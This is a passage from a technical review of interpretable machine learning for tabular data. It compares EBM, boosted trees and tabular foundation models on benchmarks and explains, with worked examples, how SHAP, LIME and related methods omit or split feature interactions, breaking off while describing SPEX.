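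Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of interpretable methods, with nine entries for regression and seven for classification. They used 137 regression and 79 binary classification datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks and tuned every method on every dataset, with up to 50 trials each. In regression, EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with IGANN and a polynomial regression that drops unneeded terms. Linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbours ranked lower. The difference in R² between EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, so a short formula often did about as well as EBM's curves and surfaces.

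This ranking depended much on properties of the data. Linear models did relatively poorly on strongly nonlinear datasets, where symbolic regression did particularly well. When one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, all methods performed similarly. Symbolic regression did relatively worse as the number of cases grew, apparently because its selection rule kept the formulas short even when there were enough data to support longer ones. Billa and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict, from such properties, how much better one method would do than another. In regression, it succeeded for most pairs of methods but not for EBM and IGANN, so an analyst can't use these properties to predict when EBM's extra flexibility, including its pair terms, will improve accuracy.

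Almost none of this worked for classification. EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped, and predictions of which method would win were rarely better than guessing the average. The results were similar when the main score, which counts only right and wrong classifications, was replaced with one that uses predicted probabilities. Noise may be part of the reason, since a yes/no outcome gives little information about the underlying probability, and noise shrinks the differences between models.

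The study also tested the models on parts of the outcome's range that were missing from the training data. The polynomial regression, which includes products of features, fell in the ranking there, while linear models with a penalty on their weights held up better. The test doesn't separate the effect of products from that of powers, but it is a reason to check the gain from flexible terms under new conditions as well as on a random split.

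Because Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, their ranking can't show how much accuracy the best interpretable model gives up. TabArena can.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have recently replaced boosted trees as the leading black-box models for tabular data. These are neural networks trained once on a huge number of tables. A user then supplies the labelled cases from a new table and the cases to predict, and the network returns predictions without further training.

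The training tables are mostly artificial. For TabAbax, a program draws a random causal graph and computes each variable as a random function of its parents, so the tables contain many kinds of curves and interactions. The first stage of training uses 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each.

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, started this line of models. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first version handled only a thousand rows of clean numbers. The second handled up to 10,000 rows and was the first such model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, and the third handles a million rows. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, the strongest variant beat the best non-foundation model on 96% of TabArena's data splits. By the end of October, two competitors, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had overtaken the standard version of TabPFN-3.5.

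The table gives TabArena ratings from Cheng and colleagues. "Gap" is the relative difference between a model's error and the best entry's error on each dataset, averaged across datasets. The first three models are averages of tuned versions, and the last two use default settings.

| Model | Regression rating | Regression gap | Classification rating | Classification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 435 | 38.7% | 1,070 | 32.1% |
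| EBM | 1,150 | 16.4% | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| LightGBM | 1,515 | 10.6% | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2,144 | 2.8% | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 2,395 | 0.7% | 1,920 | 5.7% |

EBM closes about four fifths of the gap between the linear model and LightGBM, in both regression and classification. Curves and pairs thus provide most of what boosted trees gain over straight lines. The leaderboard has no separate entry for EBM without pairs, so we can't tell how much of that gain comes from each. The remaining fifth is small but consistent enough that LightGBM should beat EBM on 89% of regression datasets and 66% of classification datasets. The regression figure is rough because it is based on only 13 datasets.

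The foundation models are much further ahead. By the same formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat EBM on 97% of all the datasets and LightGBM on 93%. LightGBM can already represent interactions of very high order, so most of TabPFN-3.5's advantage over boosted trees must come from something other than the ability to represent complex interactions, probably lower estimation error. A network trained on millions of tables has in effect learned which curves and interactions are plausible, so it needs fewer cases to find the right ones.

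An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this. TabAbax, which builds on TabICLv2, has a regression rating 336 points higher. Improving the artificial training tables alone added 228 of these points. The other 108 came with two changes to the network, one of which was a second pass over the table's columns and rows, meant to strengthen interactions between features. The better training tables therefore mattered more than the extra capacity for interactions.

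In regression, the distance between EBM and the best black box has grown from about 6 percentage points of the gap measure with LightGBM to about 16 with Kumo-Tabular. This increase can't all be credited to interactions, because an unknown part of it reflects better estimates of main effects, which a GAM could in principle match. To separate the two, researchers would have to fit additive and pairwise models to the foundation model's predictions and test them on the same held-out cases.

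The lead is also smaller on harder data. TabArena uses random splits of small and medium-sized tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, which adds tables where the test cases come from a later period or from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital. The ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular beats LightGBM 87% of the time on BeyondArena's regression datasets, against 99% on TabArena's. For classification, the figures are 82% and 95%. Prior Labs found that tuned conventional neural networks still did best on BeyondArena's grouped, temporal and large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best models on grouped and temporal data with up to 100,000 rows. EBM isn't among the 41 methods on BeyondArena's leaderboard, so it isn't known how well a good pairwise GAM would do there.

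### Where interactions add little

Averages over benchmarks hide large differences between fields. In medicine, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting diagnoses or patient outcomes. The average difference in AUC was zero in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning did better on average only in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

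If neither nonlinear effects nor interactions improve on a logistic regression, a black box can gain little accuracy over it, at least with the sample sizes usual in those studies. Clinical features may also already include the important interactions, as body mass index does for height and weight. The review predates tabular foundation models, which do best on small tables, so it doesn't show what they could add.

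In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best submissions were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave research teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and material hardship. The best of the 160 submissions had an R² of about 0.2 for those two outcomes and about 0.05 for the other four.

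This result is often cited as evidence that simple models are good enough for social prediction. It supports that for practical purposes, but it is weaker evidence that the effects of childhood circumstances are additive. Only half the families, about 2,000, were available for training. The 13,000 variables form more than 80 million possible pairs, and even strong interactions would be hard to find among them with so few cases. Most of the variation in outcomes may also depend on events that nobody recorded.

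### Where interactions add much

Choices between gambles can't be an additive function of payoffs and probabilities. Raising the chance of a prize by ten percentage points adds $10 to a gamble's expected value if the prize is $100, but only $1 if the prize is $10. Classical theories capture this interaction by multiplying each payoff by its probability. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account, transforms each with a curve before multiplying them.

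Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles, the largest experiment on risky choice until then, and fitted neural networks with different restrictions. Some networks had to follow the form of expected utility or prospect theory but could learn the curves from the data. Others could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. These context-dependent networks predicted best. The restricted networks already used the curves that best fit the data, so the remaining gain came from interactions between the features of the two gambles.

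The researchers then looked for a readable model that kept this gain. Their model has two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, and how it mixes them depends on the pair of gambles. It was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network. A readable model can sometimes capture a large contribution from interactions, provided the interactions have a simple structure and there are enough data to find it.

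In image recognition, most of the gain in accuracy comes from interactions, because a single pixel carries little information alone. A handwritten digit is still the same digit after it moves a few pixels to the left, but the brightness at each position changes. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, reported an error rate of 12% on handwritten digits for a linear classifier and under 1% for a neural network that combines neighbouring pixels. Fitting a curve to each pixel's brightness could hardly have closed that gap, because most pixels in these pictures are nearly black or nearly white, and a curve through two values is no more flexible than a line.

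Single words carry more meaning than single pixels, so additive models do better on text. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) tested models on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier that added up evidence from separate words was right 81.8% of the time, and adding pairs of neighbouring words, such as "not good", raised this to 83.1%. A network that combined words into phrases reached 85.4%. By 2019, BERT, a language model that Devlin and colleagues had first trained on a large body of general text, had reached 94.9% on a version of the same task. As with tabular foundation models, part of that last gain comes from what the network had learned beforehand, including what rare words mean, rather than from interactions.

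## What additive explanations of a black-box model leave out

On some datasets, much of a black-box model's advantage in accuracy comes from interactions between features. People who use the model for that accuracy usually need a post-hoc explanation to see what it does, and the most common explanations present a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. Such a sum has no separate term for an interaction, so the explanation either omits the interaction or splits it among the features involved.

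### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It explains one prediction in three steps:

1. For any set S of features, find v(S), the average prediction when the features in S keep the case's values and the others take values from the dataset.
2. Add the features to S one at a time, in some order, and record how much v(S) changes with each.
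3. Average each feature's changes over all possible orders.

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, write the result for feature j as

φj = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j. In every order, the changes lead from the average prediction to the prediction for this case, so the SHAP values always add up to the difference between the two.

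The running example, f = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + x1·x2, has only two orders. The average prediction is zero, v({x1}) is x1 and v({x2}) is (x2² − 1)/√2. The contribution of x1 is therefore x1 if it comes first and x1 + x1·x2 if it comes second. Averaging gives

- SHAP value of x1: x1 + x1·x2/2
- SHAP value of x2: (x2² − 1)/√2 + x1·x2/2

The table shows the calculation for x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, where the prediction is 0.12.

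| Order | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 2 | −1.88 |
| x2 first | −2 | 2.12 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | 0.12 |

The prediction depends on x1 even though x1's SHAP value is 0. The slope in x1 is 1 + x2 = −1, so raising x1 from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction from 0.12 to −0.88. The SHAP value is 0 because it is the average of 2 and −2. A model that doesn't use x1 at all could have the same SHAP values for this case.

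The SHAP value can also have a misleading sign. When x2 is between −2 and −1, as it is in about 14% of cases, an above-average x1 has a positive SHAP value, although raising x1 further would lower the prediction.

### What an equal split hides

SHAP splits every interaction equally, whatever the model. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general formula:

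φi = fi + ½·Σ fij + ⅓·Σ fijk + … + (1/d)·f12…d

A feature's SHAP value is the sum of its main effect, half of each pair interaction that involves it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. If the features are independent, these effects and interactions are the terms of the functional ANOVA. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that different functions can therefore have the same SHAP values, and that a feature can have a value of zero even if it takes part in several interactions with different signs.

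An extreme case is an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each condition independently holds half the time, neither has any effect on average, but changing either one while the alarm is sounding would silence it. SHAP gives each condition a value of 0.25 whenever the alarm sounds, which makes them look like two separate contributions.

Equal SHAP values can also come from opposite situations, as Oh (2026) illustrates with two alarms in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* Suppose again that each of two conditions holds half the time. The first alarm sounds if at least one condition holds, and in the case being explained, both do. The second alarm sounds only if both conditions hold, and in the case being explained, only the first does. The first condition has a SHAP value of 0.125 in both cases, even though it is redundant for the first alarm, because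 the second condition is enough, and blocked for the second alarm, because the second condition is missing.

To distinguish such cases, Oh compares two effects of a feature. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when the feature's value is put into other cases. The in-context effect is the average change in the prediction from replacing other values of the feature with its actual value in this case. With two features, the SHAP value is the average of these effects. For x1 in the running example at (2, −2), the standalone effect is 2 and the in-context effect is −2, so the SHAP value is 0.

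Oh then labelled the features in individual predictions by whether the context leaves their effect unchanged, amplifies it, makes it redundant, blocks it or reverses it. For random forests on four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of these labelled features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of the pairs had different labels. Some of these differences must be small, since the labels depend on thresholds, but others are substantial. In two wines, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its interaction with the rest of the wine's chemistry contributed 0.008 in one and 0.078 in the other.

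In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a standalone effect averaging about $7,800 in size. The other features added about $7,200 to this effect on average for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and removed about $8,800 for smokers below 30. A single number for smoking would hide this difference of about $16,000 between the two groups. These averages come from a few smokers among 50 test cases, and they describe the model, not the causes of medical costs.

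*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects to SHAP's equal split. If x1 and x2 both rise from 0 to 1, the product x1·x2² also rises from 0 to 1, and SHAP credits each feature with half of the increase. If credit is instead added up as both features rise together at the same rate, x1 receives a third and x2 two thirds, because x2 is squared. Both divisions are conventions, though the paper calls the equal split a bias. Raising either feature alone leaves the product at zero, so no division of the increase can describe what each feature does by itself.

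### LIME describes one neighbourhood

LIME also explains one case at a time, but it uses only similar inputs. It creates many slightly altered copies of the case, gets the black box's predictions for them, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the closer copies. The linear model's coefficients are slopes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean to put it on the same scale as SHAP values. The resulting contributions and a constant add up to the linear model's prediction.

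At (2, −2) in the running example, if the copies are spread symmetrically around the case, LIME finds a slope of −1 for x1 and −0.83 for x2, so it gets the direction of x1's effect right. LIME's contribution for x1 is −1 × 2 = −2, while the SHAP value of x1 is 0. Both calculations are correct. They differ because LIME's result depends on how the prediction changes near the case, while SHAP's depends on how the case compares with the rest of the data.

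LIME leaves out how the slopes change. Someone who used the slopes to predict the effect of raising both features by 2, to (4, 0), would expect the model's prediction to fall by 3.7, but it rises by 3.2. The curve in x2 accounts for 2.8 of the 6.8 error, and the interaction accounts for 4. LIME could not have shown either effect, because a linear model contains no curves or interactions.

### From single predictions to curves

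To describe a whole model, people usually plot one curve per feature. Besides partial dependence, there are two common ways to get one:

- Accumulated local effects (ALE) divide the feature's range into short intervals. For the cases in each interval, the method moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, averages the change in the prediction, and adds up these averages along the range.
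- A SHAP dependence plot shows each case's SHAP value for the feature against the feature's value. Averaging the points at each feature value gives a curve.

In the running example, all three methods give a straight line with slope 1 for x1. The SHAP plot also shows some of what the line leaves out. Among cases with x1 = 2, the SHAP value is 2 + x2, so the points have a standard deviation of 1 around the line. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends colouring the points by a second feature to make the interaction visible. Here, the points with high x2 would lie above the line on the right and below it on the left, a pattern the averaged curve does not show.

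Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the model is a GAM, SHAP values lie exactly on the model's own curves, on the scale where the model is additive, so there is no vertical scatter to lose. In their test on real data, the values from a standard approximate algorithm also lay almost exactly on the curves.

This also holds for correlated features, but only if v(S) fixes the known features without changing the distribution of the missing ones. A second version of SHAP averages over cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions give the same values only when the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The first version gives x2 a SHAP value of zero. The second gives it x2/4, because x2 helps predict x1. The rest of this section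 uses the first version unless stated otherwise.

### When summed curves are the best additive summary

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. In that case, the curves are the model's main effects, so rescaling them can't improve the sum.

This result no longer holds when the features are correlated. If x1 and x2 in the running example have a correlation of 0.5, partial dependence still gives a straight line for x1. The best additive summary captures part of the interaction by adding 0.4·(x1² − 1) to that line and 0.4·(x2² − 1) to the curve for x2. The averaged SHAP curves and the ALE curves contain the same extra terms with a smaller coefficient of 0.25, so they capture some of the interaction but less than the best additive summary does. The table shows the R² for predicting f with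 the sum of each method's curves.

| Summary of the model | Independent features | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sum of averaged SHAP curves, or of ALE curves | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Best additive summary | 0.67 | 0.90 |

A better score doesn't make the curves easier to interpret, because the SHAP curve for x1 now has a bend that comes from the interaction.

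### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested how much of a black-box model such curves reproduce. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 cases each and on nine synthetic designs. They explained each model with partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME, and turned each explanation into a predictor by reading one height off each curve and adding the heights to a constant. For SHAP and LIME, they first sorted the cases into 20 bins per feature and averaged the contributions in each bin.

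The comparison used cases held out from both the models and the explanations. The first two columns show the R² of the rebuilt predictions against the black box's output, before and after rescaling each curve by a fitted factor, averaged over all 13 real datasets. The last column shows how well each predictor, without rescaling, predicts the actual outcome on the eight datasets with yes/no outcomes.

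| Predictor | R² against the black box | R² after rescaling | AUC for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four) | – | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly | – | – | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly | – | – | 0.883 |
| Sum of ALE curves | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
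| Sum of LIME curves | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

Even the SHAP curves missed about a fifth of the variance in the black boxes' predictions. Part of this gap comes from interactions, but binning also adds some error. Some of the interactions may come from the choice of scale, because Selbæk and Hammer explained classifiers' predicted probabilities, and a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions on the probability scale.

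Two checks support the method. When the researchers shuffled the heights along each curve, every R² became negative, so the scores depend on the curves' shapes. They also passed the black box's own predictions through the binning step, without using any explanation. After rescaling, this gave an average R² of 0.781, lower than for partial dependence, ALE and SHAP, so the binning alone doesn't explain SHAP's lead.

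SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on correlation between features, as the theorem implies. On the real data, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets and by 0.096 on average. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, it was slightly behind every time, by 0.005 on average. ALE and partial dependence were too close to separate on the real data, even though ALE does as well as SHAP in the correlated example. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that trouble with interactions offsets ALE's advantage with correlated features, but they didn't test this.

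They also estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1–2% at the correlations typical of real tabular data. This estimate comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3, and their results on real data contradict it, since rescaling there raised the average score of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%. The average on real data would have been worse if they had not excluded one dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for the support vector machine.

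Strong correlation between features lowered the R² of summed partial dependence curves much more for the neural network than for the two kinds of tree ensemble. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85, the R² was only 0.54 for the neural network but about 0.9 for the tree ensembles. Selbæk and Hammer suspect this is because partial dependence uses predictions at combinations of feature values that rarely occur. A tree's prediction there stays within the range of its leaf values, while a neural network can extrapolate to extreme values.

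The SHAP values for a case sum to the model's prediction for that case minus the average prediction. Predicting a new case by averaging these sums over nearby cases therefore doesn't test the explanation, because any other individual values with the same sums would give the same result.

### Explaining additively or fitting an additive model

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that explaining a complex model additively leaves out the same information as fitting an additive model. The running example shows in what sense this is true. Suppose the features are independent, the noise has variance 1 and the data are unlimited.

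| | Additive model | Black box explained by summed curves |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the predictions for the outcome | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| R² of the plots for the outcome | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R² of the plots for the model's own predictions | 1 | 0.67 |

The second row supports the claim. Either set of plots teaches a reader the same thing about how the outcome depends on the features. The results on real data are roughly consistent with this, with an AUC of 0.900 for the directly fitted additive model and 0.895 for the summed SHAP curves. With finite data, the two can differ because a black box may estimate the main effects better or worse than an additive model does.

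The claim does not account for the difference in the third row. The additive model's plots fully describe how it predicts, while the black box's plots omit a third of the variance in its predictions. At (2, −2), both sets of plots show a slope of 1 for x1. The additive model's prediction does rise by 1 when x1 does, although the expected outcome falls. The black box correctly predicts the fall, so its plot misrepresents its prediction by showing a rise.

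Which error matters more depends on how people use the plots. Selbæk and Hammer argue that an accurate black box with additive explanations is a good combination, because users keep the accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown them. This argument is reasonable for someone who wants accurate predictions and a general picture of the data, but much weaker for someone who has to check a particular decision, because the plots leave out the interactions that made the black box more accurate.

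The black boxes gained 0.034 in AUC over the linear model, and the additive model captured half of that gain. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions, but some of it may come from jumps that the additive model's smooth curves can't fit.

The effects missing from the plots are not always useful for prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the effects in several classifiers and found that nearest-neighbour models relied on very high-order interactions but often predicted less accurately than a GAM. An additive explanation of such a model omits much of how it predicts, but may omit little information that helps predict the outcome.

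### What SHAP values imply about changes

People often use SHAP values to decide what to change, for example whether a loan applicant should raise their credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail completely. Their results cover explanation methods with two properties:

- Complete: the values for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.
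- Linear: if the model is additive, each feature's value is the one it would have if its curve were the whole model.

SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case being explained.

Suppose we choose how a model behaves near a case, such as whether it rises or falls with a feature, and also choose any number as that feature's SHAP value for the case. A rich enough class of models contains one that matches both choices. Piecewise-linear functions, which neural networks can represent, are rich enough. Changing the model somewhere away from the case is enough to produce the chosen SHAP value, because it shifts the average that SHAP compares the case with.

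Suppose someone uses the SHAP value to decide whether the model is rising or falling. The theorem bounds the sum of two success rates, the lowest over all rising models and the lowest over all falling models. This sum is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The bound covers only the worst case, so SHAP values may still be informative for a typical trained model.

The problem also arises without interactions. In an additive model, a SHAP value is the height of a curve at one point, which doesn't determine the slope there. The curve (x2² − 1)/√2 has the same height at x2 = −2 and x2 = 2, but it falls at the first point and rises at the second. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied one-feature models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a was drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable reference data, the sign of the SHAP value differed from the sign of the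 slope in 25% to 50% of the models.

For an additive model, plotting the SHAP values of many cases traces each feature's whole curve, so its slope is visible everywhere. Adding cases doesn't do this for a model with interactions, because the slope for x1 at (2, −2) differs from the slope at (2, 0), but the averaged curve has only one slope at x1 = 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used explanation methods to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

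These results are compatible with SHAP's good score in Selbæk and Hammer's test. That test averaged SHAP values over many cases to reproduce the level of a prediction, whereas these tasks used one SHAP value to infer a change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. In the running example, two predictions, at (2, −2) and (3, −2), are enough to show the effect of raising x1 by 1. More general questions require more predictions. The researchers calculate that roughly 20,000 predictions are enough to detect whether any small change to ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model can't change too steeply.

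### Exact Shapley values for kernel models

Computing SHAP values directly requires an average prediction for every set of features, or about a million sets for 20 features. Most programs therefore use only a sample of the sets, which makes their results approximate. For two kinds of kernel model, algorithms from 2025 compute the values without sampling or going through every set.

Mohammadi and colleagues treat models whose kernel is a product of one kernel per feature, such as the squared-exponential kernel. They remove a feature by replacing its kernel score with 1, as if the case matched every past case on that feature. A feature's contribution then depends on sums of products over all sets of features of a given size. Recursive formulas give these sums without listing the sets, as in the additive kernel of Duvenaud and colleagues. The computing time grows with the square of the number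 of features. The method handled 1,000 features, while direct calculation handled at most 20 within 20 seconds.

These values are exact, but they differ from ordinary SHAP values. Ordinary SHAP averages over plausible values of a missing feature, while this method assumes the missing feature perfectly matches every past case at once, which is impossible if the past cases differ. Its reference point is the sum of the model's weights, not the average prediction, so an analyst who wants to know how a case differs from a typical one still needs ordinary SHAP values.

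*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* uses models built from the orthogonal additive kernel, which already consist of separate main effects and interactions. It defines v(S) as the sum of all terms that involve only features in S, so each interaction is again split equally among its features. Because a Gaussian process gives a distribution over functions, the algorithm can also compute each Shapley value's variance given the data, a measure of uncertainty that ordinary SHAP values lack.

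A second algorithm in the same paper divides the variance of the predictions among the features. In the running example, this kind of division gives each feature 1 for the variance of its own main effect and 0.5 for half the variance of the interaction, a total of 1.5. The two features look equally important and interchangeable, although one has a straight-line effect and the other a curved one.

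The paper justifies the summary by noting that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could read them all. That is a good reason when many terms matter, but not for a model like the one Lu and colleagues fitted to the pumadyn robot arm, which has only two curves and one surface. Reducing these to one number per feature, even exactly, would discard a description already short enough to read.

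### When the additive share is high

Defenders of additive explanations can reply that these omissions matter little if the model is nearly additive. Suppose the interaction in the running example were a quarter as strong:

f = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + 0.25·x1·x2

With independent features, the additive share is then 97%. The slope in x1 is 1 + 0.25·x2, which is negative only when x2 is below −4, or in about three cases in 100,000. At (2, −2), the SHAP value of x1 is 1.5 and the slope is 0.5. Both are positive, so the explanation at least gives the right direction for the effect of x1. Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem covers the limiting case, in which there is no interaction and the SHAP values lie exactly on the curves.

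Some real models, such as the one Lu and colleagues fitted to the concrete data, are close to additive. One curve per feature then describes most predictions well, and an analyst who wants a general picture has little need for a more detailed explanation.

A high additive share is less reassuring when the question concerns a particular feature. In the function 6·x3 + x1·x2, with independent standard normal features, the additive share is also 97%. But the curves for x1 and x2 are flat, even though changing either one almost always changes the prediction. The share is high because x3 has a strong effect, and it provides no assurance about the other two features.

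An additive explanation can also be inaccurate for small groups of cases, even when it explains most of the variance in a model's predictions. Suppose two independent conditions each affect 10% of patients, and having both adds 30 percentage points of risk beyond their separate effects. Only 1% of patients have both, so the interaction's variance is 0.0007. If the main effects have a variance of 0.03, the best additive summary explains nearly 98% of the total. Yet it is 24 percentage points too low for every patient with both conditions, and these may be the patients for whom the prediction matters most.

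Analysts can check whether either problem affects their model by comparing the summed curves with the model's predictions on new data. The R² measures how closely the two match overall. If the largest differences all involve the same kind of case, the model probably relies on an interaction in those cases that the curves don't show.

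## Explanations that report interactions

An additive explanation has to divide each interaction among the features that take part in it. An explanation can instead give the interaction an entry of its own. For two features, this takes four predictions: with both features known, with only one or the other known, and with neither known. Writing 1 for a known feature and 0 for a missing one, the interaction is the second difference

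f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This is zero if learning x2 changes the prediction by the same amount whether or not x1 is known.

In the running example at (2, −2), SHAP's averaging over missing features gives a prediction of 0.12 when both features are known, 2 when only x1 is known, 2.12 when only x2 is known and 0 when neither is, so the second difference is −4. The explanation therefore lists 2 for x1, 2.12 for x2 and −4 for the pair, which add up to the prediction of 0.12. SHAP reports only 0 for x1 and 0.12 for x2. The longer list shows that each feature raises the prediction on its own and that their combination cancels nearly all of the rise.

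*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) interprets a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. This works only if each feature raises the prediction on its own. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) studied a random forest for house prices in which most of the influential pairs were partly redundant. For houses predicted to be cheaper than average, the separate effects were negative, so this redundancy appeared as positive interactions. A reader therefore has to compare an interaction's sign with the signs of the separate effects to tell synergy from redundancy.

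### Averaging over the other features

With three or more features, the second difference for features i and j also depends on which other features are known. For a set S of other known features, it is

Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

where v is the average prediction given the known features. An interaction index combines these differences into one number per pair. The five main indices all give zero to any pair with a feature that never affects the prediction, but they weight the sets differently:

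- The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one unit, adds the unit and the other features in random order, and averages Δij over the sets that precede the unit. With d features, the weight of S is |S|!·(d − |S| − 2)!/(d − 1)!.
- The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set S the same weight.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, has a maximum order. If this is two, a single feature gets v({i}) − v(∅), and a pair gets the average of Δij over the sets that precede both features in a random order.
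- Faith-Shap chooses one number per feature and per pair so that their sums approximate v(S) as closely as possible for all sets, with exact agreement when all features are known and when none are.
- Faith-Banzhaf solves the same regression with equal weights and no requirement of exact agreement.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) introduced the two regression-based indices under these names. To see how the five differ, suppose that each of three features adds 1 to a prediction when present, and that all three together add another 6, so the full prediction is 9.

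| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.5 | 3 | 8.25, including a constant of 0.75 |

The first two rows use ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values for the single features. These already contain a share of the interaction, so adding the values for the pairs counts that share twice. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a correction called n-Shapley values, which restores the right total. Here it gives the same entries as Faith-Shap.

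Shapley-Taylor gives each feature the expected 1 and divides the extra 6 equally among the pairs. But when only two features are present, its entries add up to 4, while the model predicts 2. Faith-Shap's entries add up to 3 in that case and to 0 when only one feature is present, so they are off by 1 each time. Faith-Shap fits the partial inputs better overall, but it gives 0 to a feature that adds 1 on its own. No set of values for single features and pairs can avoid such errors, because the model contains a three-way interaction.

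### The cost of searching

Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the number of interactions to measure by first picking out influential words with Integrated Gradients and then measuring interactions only among those. In a classifier of film reviews, the negation in "won't be disappointed" produced an interaction equal to 78% of the total change in the score. Another interaction, equal to 48%, linked "crisp" to the "A" at the start of the review, although "A" had almost no effect alone. This method can miss words whose effects cancel, because it excludes words with attributions near zero before measuring interactions.

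### How SPEX finds interactions in long inputs

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions in inputs with around 1,000 parts without listing all the possible ones. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified the double negative as an interaction.

SPEX describes a model's output under every possible masking of one input. It writes the output as a sum of coefficients, one for each set of parts, each multiplied by +1 if an even number of the set's parts are visible and by −1 if an odd number are. For two features, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the second difference, or −1 in the running example. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and finds them in four steps:

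1. **Masking.** The method creates three families of 256 masks, each consisting of all combinations of eight random patterns, and records the model's output for every mask.
2. **Fourier transform.** A transform turns each family's 256 outputs into 256 sums of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
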